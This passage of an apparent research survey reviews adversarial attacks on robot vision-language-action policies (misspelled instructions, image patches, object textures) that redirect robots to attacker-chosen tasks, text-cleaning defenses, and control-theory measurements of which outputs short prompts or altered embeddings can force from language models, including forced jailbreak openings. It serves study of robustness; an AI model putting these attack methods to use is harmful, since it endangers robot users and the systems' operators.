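The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against seven of the nine models, and successful edits changed 3.4 characters on average. (The paper calls its edit counts medians, but one of them is 3.7, which can't be the median of whole numbers, so they are probably means.) When an attack made the robot fail its original task, the robot nearly always completed the task the attacker had chosen. For π0.5, 98.4 percent of attacks made the robot fail the original task, and 98.1 percent made it complete the attacker's task.

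The researchers also traced how one edit acts inside π0.5. The model splits "staove" into the pieces "st", "a", "o" and "ve". When the researchers replaced the network's internal values for these pieces with the values from the original instruction, the first planned movements no longer resembled those for the target. Doing the same for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The attack therefore works mainly through the misspelled destination word, at least at the start of the run. The trace does not show why misspelling "stove" sends the robot to the plate rather than somewhere else.

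For the tests on a real arm, the researchers trained three of the models on 20 tabletop tasks and ran the search for edits on the robot itself. Each condition had 15 trials, in which an operator moved the objects by up to about 3 centimeters and turned them by up to about 15 degrees. The robots performed the original tasks reliably under normal instructions, but their success rate fell sharply under the edited ones. These trials matter because in simulation, the researchers judged each edit by a single run from the same starting arrangement they had used to find it, so a simulated success shows only that the target is reachable from that start.

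### Switching between tasks the robot already knows

The success rates cover only cases where the robot completed the original task under the normal instruction and reached the target under a plain request for it. Counting every case where the plain request failed as a target not reached would lower the rate from 88.6 percent to at most 63 percent for Octo, and from 97.5 percent to at most 89 percent for π0.5.

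Because of this filter, every target is a task the model can already perform when asked. The search also depends on this, since it uses the model's response to the plain request as a guide. A high success rate therefore shows that small edits can switch a robot from one known task to another. It is not evidence that an edit could make the arm throw the bowl or strike a person, and the method could not search for such behavior unless some instruction already produced it.

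The study usually selects one target for each attack, so these success rates measure how often a chosen switch works across many scenes. Like the sensor attack rates, they do not measure coverage.

Other studies raise doubts about how strongly these models respond to instructions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that models were largely insensitive to changes in wording, and in further tests the models tended to ignore instructions completely. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that typically reverted to the task it had learned when it was instructed to do a different one. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with random sentences reduced success for all four policies tested, but swapping a noun generally had a smaller effect. If a model ignores its instruction, neither an edit nor a plain request for another task can redirect it. The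 high success of plain requests in the study by Puthumanaillam and colleagues is therefore surprising.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report results in *SABER* that are also hard to reconcile with it. They trained a language model to edit instructions so that robots fail, then tested it on tasks it had not practiced on. It could make up to 200 character edits but used 13 on average. Success across six robot models fell from 93.9 to 73.3 percent. For π0.5, it fell by 46.7 percentage points on the Goal tasks, 6.7 on the Spatial tasks and not at all on the Object tasks. Yet Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected π0.5 in 98.8 percent of Object cases, even though redirecting a robot is harder than making it fail and their limit on edits was much smaller.

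Part of the gap probably comes from the search, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues look for a new edit in every episode and try it on the robot. The scenes may also matter. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In other groups, a model might learn to recognize the task from the objects in view. That would explain the results of Wu and colleagues, but it would make the 98.8 percent even harder to explain.

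### Correcting the instruction before the robot receives it

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested defenses that clean up the text first. They used π0.5 on the Goal tasks and let the attacker repeat the search with each defense in place.

| Defense | Attack success | Share of normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardize Unicode characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Remove extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
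| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replace with the nearest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The suite-by-suite results list 97.9 percent, not 95.1, for the same model and tasks without a defense. Removing punctuation helped more than one might expect, given that the attacker could still change letters. Spell correction misses some changes, such as the symbol in "st@ove". The last defense compares the text with a list of approved commands and passes on the closest match.

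The two strongest defenses have an advantage in this test. An edit is admissible only if spell correction recovers the original verb, object and destination, and the original is the closest known command. The attacker can therefore use only edits that these defenses should mostly be able to undo. The admissibility check and the last defense even use the same similarity score, so almost no attack should survive. The 7.4 percent that do may exploit a difference between the two procedures. For example, the admissibility check corrects spelling first, while the defense does not.

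An attacker who doesn't need to disguise the edit could write "plate". If putting the bowl on the plate is an approved command, the defense would pass the instruction on unchanged. The 7.4 percent therefore applies to disguised edits, and we can infer little from it about attackers who can replace the whole instruction.

The defense reduced π0.5's normal performance by about 6 percent, but the effect may depend on the model. *Harness Compilation* (2026) reports a test that replaced each instruction to another model, X-VLA, with the nearest of ten training commands. Over 600 episodes, most of them with some disturbance to the scene, camera or text, the success rate rose from 59.7 to 60.7 percent. Neither figure accounts for users who want something that is not on the list.

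### Attacks through images and objects

Correcting the instruction text cannot stop an attack that alters only the camera image. Ye and colleagues trained one image change for each pair of tasks and applied it at every planning round, without adapting it to the scene. The change could shift each color value by at most 8/255 of its range. Across five models, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2 percent of runs on the ten layouts used to train the change and in 75.9 percent on ten new layouts. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

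These results are closer to measuring a controllable set than the text results are, because one image change had to work from many starting layouts. However, the attack requires the model's weights, and its targets are again tasks the model can perform when asked. Rewording the user's instruction barely affected these attacks, which succeeded 76.0 percent of the time on new layouts.

Ye and colleagues also tested patches, small pictures that cover part of the image. Patches covering about 3.5 percent of the image redirected the robot in 53.5 percent of runs on familiar layouts and 50.6 percent on new ones. With a printed patch on the wall, a real arm told to pick up a toy bee picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. With a patch trained on fixed examples, it did so in 4 of 15.

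Most other studies of attacks on these models show only that the robot fails. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on OpenVLA through text, images and both together. OpenVLA failed in 82 percent of runs on average with random code added to the instruction, and in every run with a patch on the robot's arm. These rates include failures that would have happened anyway. OpenVLA failed on 19 percent of Goal tasks under one kind of image noise, but *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured a failure rate of 23.6 percent on the same group of tasks without any attack.

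Chen and colleagues changed the surface texture of the objects the robot handles. Their "targeted" version trains the texture to draw the gripper toward an alternative target, and it raised the failure rate to as high as 96.7 percent on one group of tasks. They also report that the robot's actions stayed close to the intended ones, but small action errors can add up to a different outcome. They don't report how often the robot reached the alternative target.

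Comparisons of attacks can blur the difference between disrupting a robot's task and making the robot do what the attacker chose. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an early set of three patch attacks, which maximize the error in the robot's actions, disturb the direction of its movement, or force a specific trajectory. The benchmark *AttackVLA* (2025) groups all three as attacks that disrupt the task. Its score of 100 percent for the trajectory attack on OpenVLA therefore measures disruption, not how often the robot followed the chosen trajectory. The benchmark separately scores one chosen behavior, making the robot stop moving. The best attack of this kind succeeded in 95.4 percent of cases on OpenVLA and 59.8 percent on π0-FAST.

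| Study | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | up to 12 characters | chosen task done, original failed | 82.8 to 97.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | whole image, slightly | chosen task done | 75.9% on new layouts |
| Ye and colleagues | patch in the image | chosen task done | 50.6% on new layouts |
| *AttackVLA* | image | robot stops moving | 59.8 to 95.4% for the best attack |
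| Wu and colleagues | up to 200 characters | original task fails | success falls by 20.6 points |
| Chen and colleagues | object texture | original task fails | 71.2 to 90.5%, by model |
| Yan and colleagues | text, image or both | original task fails | 40 to 100%, by attack |

The first four rows add a preselected behavior to an inner estimate of the reachable set, while the other three show only that the robot can fail.

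Defenses against image attacks have the same measurement problem. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took weight changes that protect a model on some tasks and applied them to models trained for other tasks. On a real robot arm attacked with printed patches, average success rose from 20.3 to 45.8 percent. More than half of the runs still failed, and the success rate doesn't distinguish failures where the robot fumbled from those where it did what an attacker wanted.

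## Which outputs short prompts can reach in a language model

Coverage is easier to measure for language models than for robots, because the next token always comes from a fixed vocabulary. A researcher can draw target tokens from it at random, search for a short prompt that produces each one, and use the success rate to estimate how much of the vocabulary short prompts can produce. Bhargava and colleagues did this in 2023 for Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found prompts of up to ten tokens that produced 46 percent of the randomly drawn targets.

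### Text as the state of a system

Bhargava and colleagues apply control theory to a language model by treating the text so far as the system's state. At each step, either the user or the model adds one token. The user's tokens are the control input, and the readout map returns the last r tokens. The state grows with every step, unlike a robot's state, which has a fixed number of positions and speeds.

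Suppose the fixed text is "The capital of France is" and the target is "Rome". The user may put up to k tokens before the fixed text but may not change it. These control tokens could also come after the fixed text, as when a customer writes to a chatbot that already has a company's instructions. The researchers put them first because system prompts come first, and because the target then directly follows the fixed text. They exclude the trivial solution in which the user types the target.

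A language model normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The researchers make it always choose the most likely token, so that each prompt has a single result. The reachable set for one output token is then

Rᵏ(x₀) = { most likely next token after u + x₀ : u is a string of at most k tokens },

where x₀ is the fixed text, u is the prompt and k is the perturbation budget.

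### Whether gibberish should count

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, had already asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state, but they considered only meaningful sentences. They define these as sentences that one could assemble from pieces of sentences found on the internet, whether or not the result is true or sensible.

The paper gives two reasons for excluding gibberish inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A model's training also provides little basis for predicting how it will respond to gibberish, so a theory that includes such inputs can't be used to determine which outputs are reachable.

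Soatto and colleagues let the model choose tokens at random, so almost any sentence has some chance of appearing. They therefore call a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes that sentence nearly certain to appear within a limited number of steps. They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in this sense.

The conclusion depends on a postulate that is close to the conclusion itself. The postulate is that every meaningful sentence is the model's response to some meaningful input, and that inputs and responses match one-to-one if sentences with the same meaning count as one. The researchers call this "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments too large to run today. One of their theorems also requires that each choice of one particular token produce a different output when the rest of the context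 is fixed. If the output is the next token, this fails whenever two choices lead to the same next token.

Bhargava and colleagues allow any string of tokens as input or output. They argue that results restricted to meaningful sentences are hard to use in practice because users can type nonsense. The search method they use, which does not require prompts to make sense, had already produced prompts that made safety-trained models write objectionable content.

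Which prompts to include depends on who will be writing them. An attacker can use any string, so leaving out gibberish would understate the risk of misuse. But a company that wants to know what its customers can get from a chatbot learns little from a prompt that no customer would write. A behavior found with a nonsense prompt belongs in the inner estimate for arbitrary strings, though it may not be reachable with readable ones.

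### k-ε controllability and the search for prompts

No one can check every output from every text, so Bhargava and colleagues define a measure that works with samples. Let D be a collection of pairs, each with a fixed text x₀ and a target y. A model is k-ε controllable on D if

Pr( y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ) ≤ ε

for a pair drawn at random from D. If at least 97 percent of the targets are reachable with ten tokens or fewer, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

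The measure averages over pairs, so it can hide large differences between texts. A model that reaches every target from 97 of 100 texts and none from the other three has the same ε as a model that misses 3 percent of the targets from each text. The first model's strict controllable set is empty, while the second's may contain most of the targets.

The search tries one-token prompts first and moves to longer ones only if those fail. To build prompts of up to three tokens, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that makes the target most probable. It then tries every token in front of that one, and so on.

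For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, the search uses a method called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts from a random prompt and calculates how the target's probability would change if the numbers that represent each prompt token changed slightly. It uses this to pick 128 promising replacement tokens for each position. It then tests 768 prompts that each differ from the current one by a single token, keeps the best, and repeats the process 34 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this took about two minutes per target on an Nvidia A100 processor.

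### The 2023 results

The fixed texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Bhargava and colleagues used three kinds of target: the token that came next in the article, each of the 75 tokens the model gave the highest probability, and tokens drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.2% of 5,000 | 98.6% of 5,000 | 97.0% of 500 |
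| 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% of 1,875 | 85.5% of 1,875 | 85.7% of 750 |
| Randomly drawn tokens | 46.4% of 616 | not tested | not tested |

Only the last row estimates coverage of the vocabulary. Averaged over the texts, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at least roughly 46 percent of Falcon-7b's 65,536 tokens. With 616 pairs, the sampling error is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The first row tests one target per text, and the model would have produced some of those targets without any prompt.

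In the second row, the 1,875 pairs come from only 25 texts with 75 targets each, and the 750 pairs for Falcon-40b come from only ten texts. A few unusually difficult texts could therefore change these percentages noticeably. The three models are also hard to compare, because Llama's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens.

Some of the tokens to which Falcon-7b gave the lowest probabilities became its most likely next token after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the randomly drawn targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was only weakly related to the length of the prompt it needed. The success rate was much higher for the 75 most likely tokens, but a random sample of 616 would barely reflect this. Those 75 make up about 0.1 percent of the vocabulary, so the sample would contain fewer than one of them on average. The results suggest that being near the top of the ranking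 makes a token much easier to reach, while differences further down matter little.

In the tests with the true next token, the fixed text was 8 to 32 tokens long, so a ten-token prompt made up from about a quarter to more than half of the whole input. The same prompt would be a small part of a long conversation. Bhargava and colleagues call for tests with longer texts.

### What a failed search leaves open

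The search failed for more than half of the randomly drawn tokens, but many of them may still be reachable. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens, while the search tests roughly 300,000 prompts for each target, about 200,000 with up to three tokens and 100,000 longer ones. A failed search might have succeeded with a different random starting prompt or a few more rounds. The measured ε is therefore an upper limit on the share of unreachable pairs in the sample.

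The search can miss even a one-token prompt that works, although it tries all of them. Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of 40 percent and a rival token 45 percent, while another gives the target 30 percent and no rival more than 20. Only the second prompt makes the target the most likely token, but the search keeps the first because it gives the target a higher probability. Recording the most likely token in all 65,536 runs would avoid this problem and give the exact reachable set for one-token prompts, without running the model again.

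Some tokens could be unreachable because of how the model chooses its next token. It scores each token in its vocabulary by how well the token's vector matches a vector computed from the text. If a token's vector lies in the interior of the region spanned by the others, some other token scores higher whatever the text. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, and found no such tokens. Falcon and Llama came later, so the result doesn't rule out such tokens in them, but it makes this explanation less likely.

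### Why one token is a narrow behavior

Reaching a token means only that a prompt makes the model produce that token, a word or part of a word, next. If a prompt makes the model begin its answer with "Yes", the rest of the answer may still be a refusal. But a forced opening can also affect what follows. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) describes attacks that force an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model is more likely to continue with the harmful text. Success rates for single tokens don't show how often an opening has this effect.

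For longer outputs, the number of available prompts limits coverage. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to only one continuation of a given text, so the number of reachable outputs cannot exceed the number of prompts. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of up to ten tokens and about 10⁹⁶ outputs of 20 tokens. These prompts can therefore reach fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ of the outputs from that text, whatever method is used to search for them.

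The true share is even smaller, because different inputs often have the same result. In one GPT-2 test in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), more than 30 percent of the choices for a hidden part of the model's state led to the same visible output for up to 100 steps.

Such a tiny coverage figure is little guide to what users or attackers can do, because nearly all 20-token strings are gibberish that no one wants. The restriction that Soatto and colleagues propose is useful here. A study of longer outputs could allow any string as a prompt but measure coverage over a list of meaningful outputs, or over broader categories such as "gives the requested instructions" and "refuses".

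### The self-attention control theorem

Bhargava and colleagues complement their searches with the theorem mentioned earlier, which shows that k control tokens cannot make a single self-attention layer produce some outputs because they differ too much from what the fixed text produces.

A self-attention layer represents each token by a vector. It multiplies this vector by three matrices, W_q, W_key and W_v, to get a query, a key and a value. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens. Token j's weight in this average is proportional to

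exp( queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d ),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The theorem uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | number of control tokens |
| yᵢ* | desired output at position i of the fixed text |
| aᵢ | output at position i with the fixed text alone |
| aᵢ⊥ | the part of aᵢ at right angles to yᵢ* |
| gᵢ | sum of the exponentials above over the fixed tokens |
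| M_u, M_x | greatest length of a control token's vector and of a fixed token's vector |
| σ_q, σ_key, σ_v | the most that W_q, W_key and W_v can stretch a vector (their largest singular values) |
| α | σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d |

The desired output is unreachable with k control tokens if, for at least one position i,

|aᵢ⊥| > k · e^α · σ_v · M_u / gᵢ.

The proof splits the output into a part from the fixed text and a part from the control tokens. Let c be the sum of the exponentials for the control tokens, and b the weighted average of their values. The output is then

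(gᵢaᵢ + cb) / (gᵢ + c).

If this equals the desired output yᵢ*, it has no component perpendicular to yᵢ*. The control tokens must therefore cancel the fixed text's perpendicular component, which requires gᵢ|aᵢ⊥| = c|b⊥|, where b⊥ is the component of b perpendicular to yᵢ*.

But the control tokens' contribution is bounded. A fixed token's query has length at most σ_q M_x and a control token's key has length at most σ_key M_u, so no exponent can exceed α. Hence c is at most k·e^α. Each control token's value has length at most σ_v M_u, so their average does too. If gᵢ|aᵢ⊥| is greater than k·e^α·σ_v·M_u, the control tokens cannot cancel it. Dividing by gᵢ gives the theorem.

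For example, suppose the fixed text has 20 tokens whose exponentials are all 1, so gᵢ = 20. The fixed text alone produces an output of length 3 pointing straight up, while the desired output points to the right. Each control token has an exponential of at most 2 and a value of length at most 5. With k control tokens, the right side of the condition is k × 2 × 5 / 20, or k/2. This is less than 3 for up to five control tokens, so the theorem rules out the desired output in those cases. Even if all five have an exponential of 2 and a value of length 5 pointing straight down, the output still has an upward part of (60 − 50)/30, or one third.

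Six tokens can cancel the upward part exactly, and the theorem only tests whether cancellation is possible, so it no longer rules out the desired output. But the output is still unreachable, because all six tokens would have to push straight down, which leaves nothing to push the output to the right.

The bound can be much looser when α is large, because α is calculated as if a query and a key line up perfectly in the directions where the matrices stretch them most. In the example, raising only α, from about 0.7 to 10, would change the right side from k/2 to about 5,500k. A single control token would then make the theorem uninformative. Bhargava and colleagues don't calculate the bound for the Falcon and Llama models they searched.

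A larger gᵢ makes more outputs unreachable, because the fixed text then has more weight in the average. The paper's discussion at one point mistakenly suggests that a larger gᵢ may make outputs easier to reach.

### Why the bound does not cover a whole model

The theorem treats the vectors of the fixed text as constant, which is true only in the first layer. That layer mixes information from the control tokens into these vectors, so in the second layer gᵢ and aᵢ depend on the prompt. Extending the theorem to later layers would require limits on how far the prompt can change gᵢ and aᵢ, and these limits would probably grow looser with each layer, as interval bounds for neural networks do.

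Other parts of the model can make outputs reachable that attention alone cannot produce. A language model adds each layer's input to its output through a residual connection and applies further nonlinear functions between attention layers. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a sizable range of weights, attention alone cannot produce every possible output, even if someone can set every input vector freely. They also prove that attention can produce every output when it has a standard normalization step before it and a residual connection around it. Users choose tokens, not arbitrary vectors, so this doesn't mean that a prompt exists for every output.

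The theorem rules out an exact output vector, but a model chooses the same token for a whole region of vectors. Proving that no prompt of k tokens leads to "Rome" would require ruling out every vector that gives "Rome" the highest score.

### Newer models and longer outputs

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2023 token measurements on newer models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that connects control theory and language models, and its account of prompting still relies on the 2023 definitions and the attention bound. The percentages for Falcon and Llama are therefore best treated as historical results. They may be too high or too low for current models, whose training differs in many ways.

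The closest extension targets a full set of next-token probabilities instead of a single token, a problem Bhargava and colleagues had listed as open. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for inputs that make a model's probabilities match a chosen target. They tested GPT-2, Falcon-7B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3-8B, using both ordinary prompts and soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to real tokens.

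Soft prompts could easily match target distributions that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens or spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary. Targets between these extremes were the hardest to match, but they were easier if a few tokens stood out clearly from the rest. Models with random weights showed the same overall pattern, so training doesn't seem to cause it. Targets produced by a language model were easier to match than random ones, even if they came from a different model than the one being prompted.

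Ordinary prompts generally matched the targets less well than soft prompts did. This suggests that part of the difficulty of reaching a token comes from having to use real tokens or search for them, rather than from the model's final choice among tokens. But even soft prompts failed for some targets. The study measures how close the best attempt came, so its results can't be converted into a share of reachable tokens.

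*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how far a behavior is from what a model normally does by the number of soft-prompt tokens needed to produce it. This number plays much the same role as k. A behavior that no number of tokens can produce may be unreachable through the input. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies the harder case in which learned vectors must encode a whole arbitrary text for a model with fixed weights. Both studies cover outputs longer than one token, but neither shows which outputs someone could reach by typing.

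For outputs of more than one token, Jiang and Haghtalab prove a limit that holds even when every input vector can be chosen freely. In their setup, the model produces an output vector, takes it as the next input, and produces a second vector. The residual connection carries the first vector through to the second output, and the rest of the model can add only a bounded amount. The distance between the two vectors is therefore bounded, and some pairs can't be produced by any input. Ordinary models turn each output into a token before feeding it back, so this limit doesn't directly rule out any text.

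Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never produces internal states that a prompt could also produce. Because prompts are countable, the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point almost never leads to another. The result also covers steering vectors calculated from the model's own activations, which are common in practice. In tests on three open models, the researchers found no prompt whose internal states came close to the steered ones.

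Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect, which is a useful warning against adding steered behaviors to an inner estimate for prompts. But the proof concerns exact internal states, and many different internal states lead to the same text. A model that gives dangerous instructions when steered might therefore also give them in response to a prompt that produces a different internal state.

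*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies control theory to Mamba, a type of language model that carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. It scores how strongly each token influences all later outputs, using a calculation similar to a Gramian. The score shows which tokens matter, but not which outputs a user can reach by changing them.

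The main measurements of newer models in multi-turn conversations come from Cheng and colleagues. They used random sampling with statistical guarantees to test models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and found that these models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks.

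## How reach grows with the size of the allowed change

Prompts of up to ten tokens reached 46 percent of the randomly drawn targets in Falcon-7b, but that percentage applies only to a ten-token budget. Reach never falls as the budget grows. The number of possible inputs limits reach when the budget is small. A fixed-point theorem shows that many networks can produce any output if the size of the input is unlimited. Experiments on language models cover part of the range in between.

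### The counting bound

As mentioned earlier, a model that always picks the most likely token cannot have more reachable outputs than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the share of all t-token outputs that k free tokens can reach is therefore at most

Vᵏ / Vᵗ = V^(k−t).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free tokens can reach at most 0.002 percent of the 11-token outputs. For 12-token outputs, the limit is another 50,000 times lower. An eleventh free token raises the limit for 11-token outputs to 100 percent, which rules none of them out.

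A similar bound holds if the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose an output counts as reached when some prompt gives it a probability of at least q. The output probabilities for any one prompt add up to at most 1, so each prompt can reach at most 1/q outputs, and all Vᵏ prompts together can reach at most Vᵏ/q. For q = 1/2, this limit is 2Vᵏ, only twice the limit without random sampling.

The bound limits the share of all outputs that prompts can reach, but a short prompt can still make a model recite a long poem that it has memorized. We also learn little about broad categories of behavior from counting inputs, since 50,000 one-token prompts could in principle reach every entry on a list of 50,000 behaviors. Counting is even less informative for camera images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and if each can shift by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are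 17^150,528 allowed images, which is more than the number of behaviors on any realistic list for a robot.

### Bits of control over a language model

Someone who can change the vectors that represent tokens, instead of the tokens themselves, has far more inputs to choose from. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; first released in 2023) measured how much text such an attacker can dictate. In one example, the context was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers that represent the word "A" made the model continue with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem.

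Chatbot users normally can't make such changes. But some systems insert encoded images or retrieved documents directly into the model as vectors, and Fort points out that whoever controls those sources may also control the vectors.

Fort's explanation compares the amount of information on each side. Suppose the vector at one position has d numbers of p bits each, so that it holds dp bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits, and dictating κ tokens takes κ log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of control over the input for each bit of control over the output, then

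χ · κ · log₂ V = dp, and so κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

With d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, a vector holds 8,192 bits and an output token takes 15.6 bits. If χ is 20, the attacker can dictate 8,192 / (20 × 15.6), or about 26 tokens, per attacked position. If every input bit controlled one output bit, the attacker could dictate about 525 tokens.

The formula predicts that the number of dictated tokens grows in proportion to the number of attacked positions. To test this, Fort made contexts and target texts from randomly chosen vocabulary tokens and adjusted the attacked vectors with 300 steps of gradient descent. Fort then recorded the target length at which the model predicted half of the target's tokens correctly. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, this length was 124 tokens for one attacked position, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight.

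The number of tokens a change can control is also divided among the contexts it must work in, as the theory predicts. When a single change had to produce eight different targets after eight different contexts, the length of each target fell from 124 tokens to 17. This is one reason a controllable set, which requires success from many starting points, can be so much smaller than a reachable set.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Tokens per attacked position (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
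|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort describes χ as remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25 bits. The Pythia models fit this range even though their parameter counts differ by a factor of 40, but the other three models lie above it. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have equally wide vectors, yet the attacker controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B. Fort calculates χ from κ with the formula above, so χ doesn't measure resistance independently of κ. The calculation assumes that all 16 bits of each number matter, which Fort doubts.

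The budget in these experiments is the number of attacked positions. At each position, the attacker can change the numbers by any amount. The results therefore show how reach grows with the number of positions attacked, but not with the size of the change at each one. In Pythia-70M, putting up to about 100 tokens between the attacked position and the target did not weaken the attack, and its strength declined slowly beyond that.

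### Replacing tokens

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing whole tokens at the start of a 40-token context. Fort chose the replacements one token at a time, as Bhargava and colleagues did for their shortest prompts. Reaching the same 50 percent mark took about 12 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 17 for two tokens and 33 for four. On average, that is about eight input tokens per output token.

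By the formula, a token should give the attacker about 1/525 as much control as a vector, because a token carries 15.6 bits and a vector carries 8,192. The measured ratio was about 1/200, which Fort considers a close match for such a simple theory. Tokens were more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits to control each output bit, compared with 22 for vectors. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

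By the counting bound, dictating random text takes at least about one input token per output token. The search needed eight, so the true requirement may be anywhere between one and eight. The search never revised earlier choices, and a better search might need fewer tokens.

### Later tests of the scaling law

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one or more free vectors in front of a text and adjusted them until the model predicted at least 99 percent of the text's tokens. They too found that reach grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, close to the longest text it can process. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, about an eighth fewer than proportional growth would give.

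They also found that the length of a text is a poor measure of how hard it is to reach. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words. The difference largely disappears when surprise is counted instead, with a token the model gives a probability of 1/8 counting as 3 bits. One vector reduced the model's total surprise by about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 bits for random words. Fort's formula counts the full log₂ V bits for every token, which suits random targets. Each token of ordinary text requires fewer bits, so an attacker can dictate a longer passage if the model already gives it a high probability.

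A score of 99 percent can overstate what an attacker would get. Kuratov and colleagues supplied the correct earlier tokens each time the model predicted the next one, and Fort defines a successful attack the same way. When a model writes by itself, a wrong token becomes part of its input and affects everything after it. *Progressive Cramming* reports that with vectors that scored about 99 percent, less than half a percent of the tokens were correct when the model wrote by itself. The few errors counted in those scores were almost all in the first two tokens, where they did the most damage.

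The method in that paper avoids the problem by adding one target token at a time and moving on only when the model reproduces the whole text so far. On average, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,438 tokens of book text exactly, and Pythia-1.4B 430. A variant that restricts the search to fewer dimensions raised these averages to 1,697 and 500.

For Pythia-1.4B, this is about three times the 160 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues found, although the new criterion is stricter. Their search removed about 790 bits of surprise, or one output bit for every 41 input bits, compared with 13 to 14 input bits for Llama-3.1-8B. They suggested that newer models use their vectors better because they are better trained. The later search removed up to about 1,870 bits in Pythia, which lowers its figure to 17 input bits per output bit, but Llama's figure hardly changed. Much of the apparent difference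 between the two models therefore came from the search.

The number of layers also matters, although it doesn't appear in Fort's formula. In a version of Qwen3-8B cut to its first layer and briefly retrained, one vector could control 119 tokens. With eight layers it could control 625, and with all 36 it could control 774. The vectors are equally wide in all three cases, so χ must fall as layers are added. The paper reports that capacity rises with depth in every model family, but in its own results for SmolLM2-1.7B, one vector could control 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, perhaps because the shortened version had received extra training.

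Making a model produce a particular long text is also different from getting it to use its abilities. The researchers put these vectors in front of multiple-choice questions, with the original text still in place. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 62 to 41 percent. On a test that required written answers, accuracy dropped to almost zero and the output contained no valid answers, while a random vector did little harm. An attacker could use such a vector to produce a particular text, but probably not to make the model solve a new problem.

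### Producing any output from an unlimited input

At the far end of the curve, the input can be any vector of any length. Modern language models consist of blocks that normalize their input x, apply a function f to the result, and add the original input back:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then applies a fixed scaling and shift. The function f can be a self-attention layer or another part of the network. Jiang and Haghtalab's result for attention, mentioned earlier, is one case of a theorem that g is surjective for any continuous function f, meaning that g can produce every vector y.

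However long x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero. A continuous function cannot grow without limit on such a region, so f(LN(x)) never exceeds some length M. An input that produces y must satisfy

x = y − f(LN(x)).

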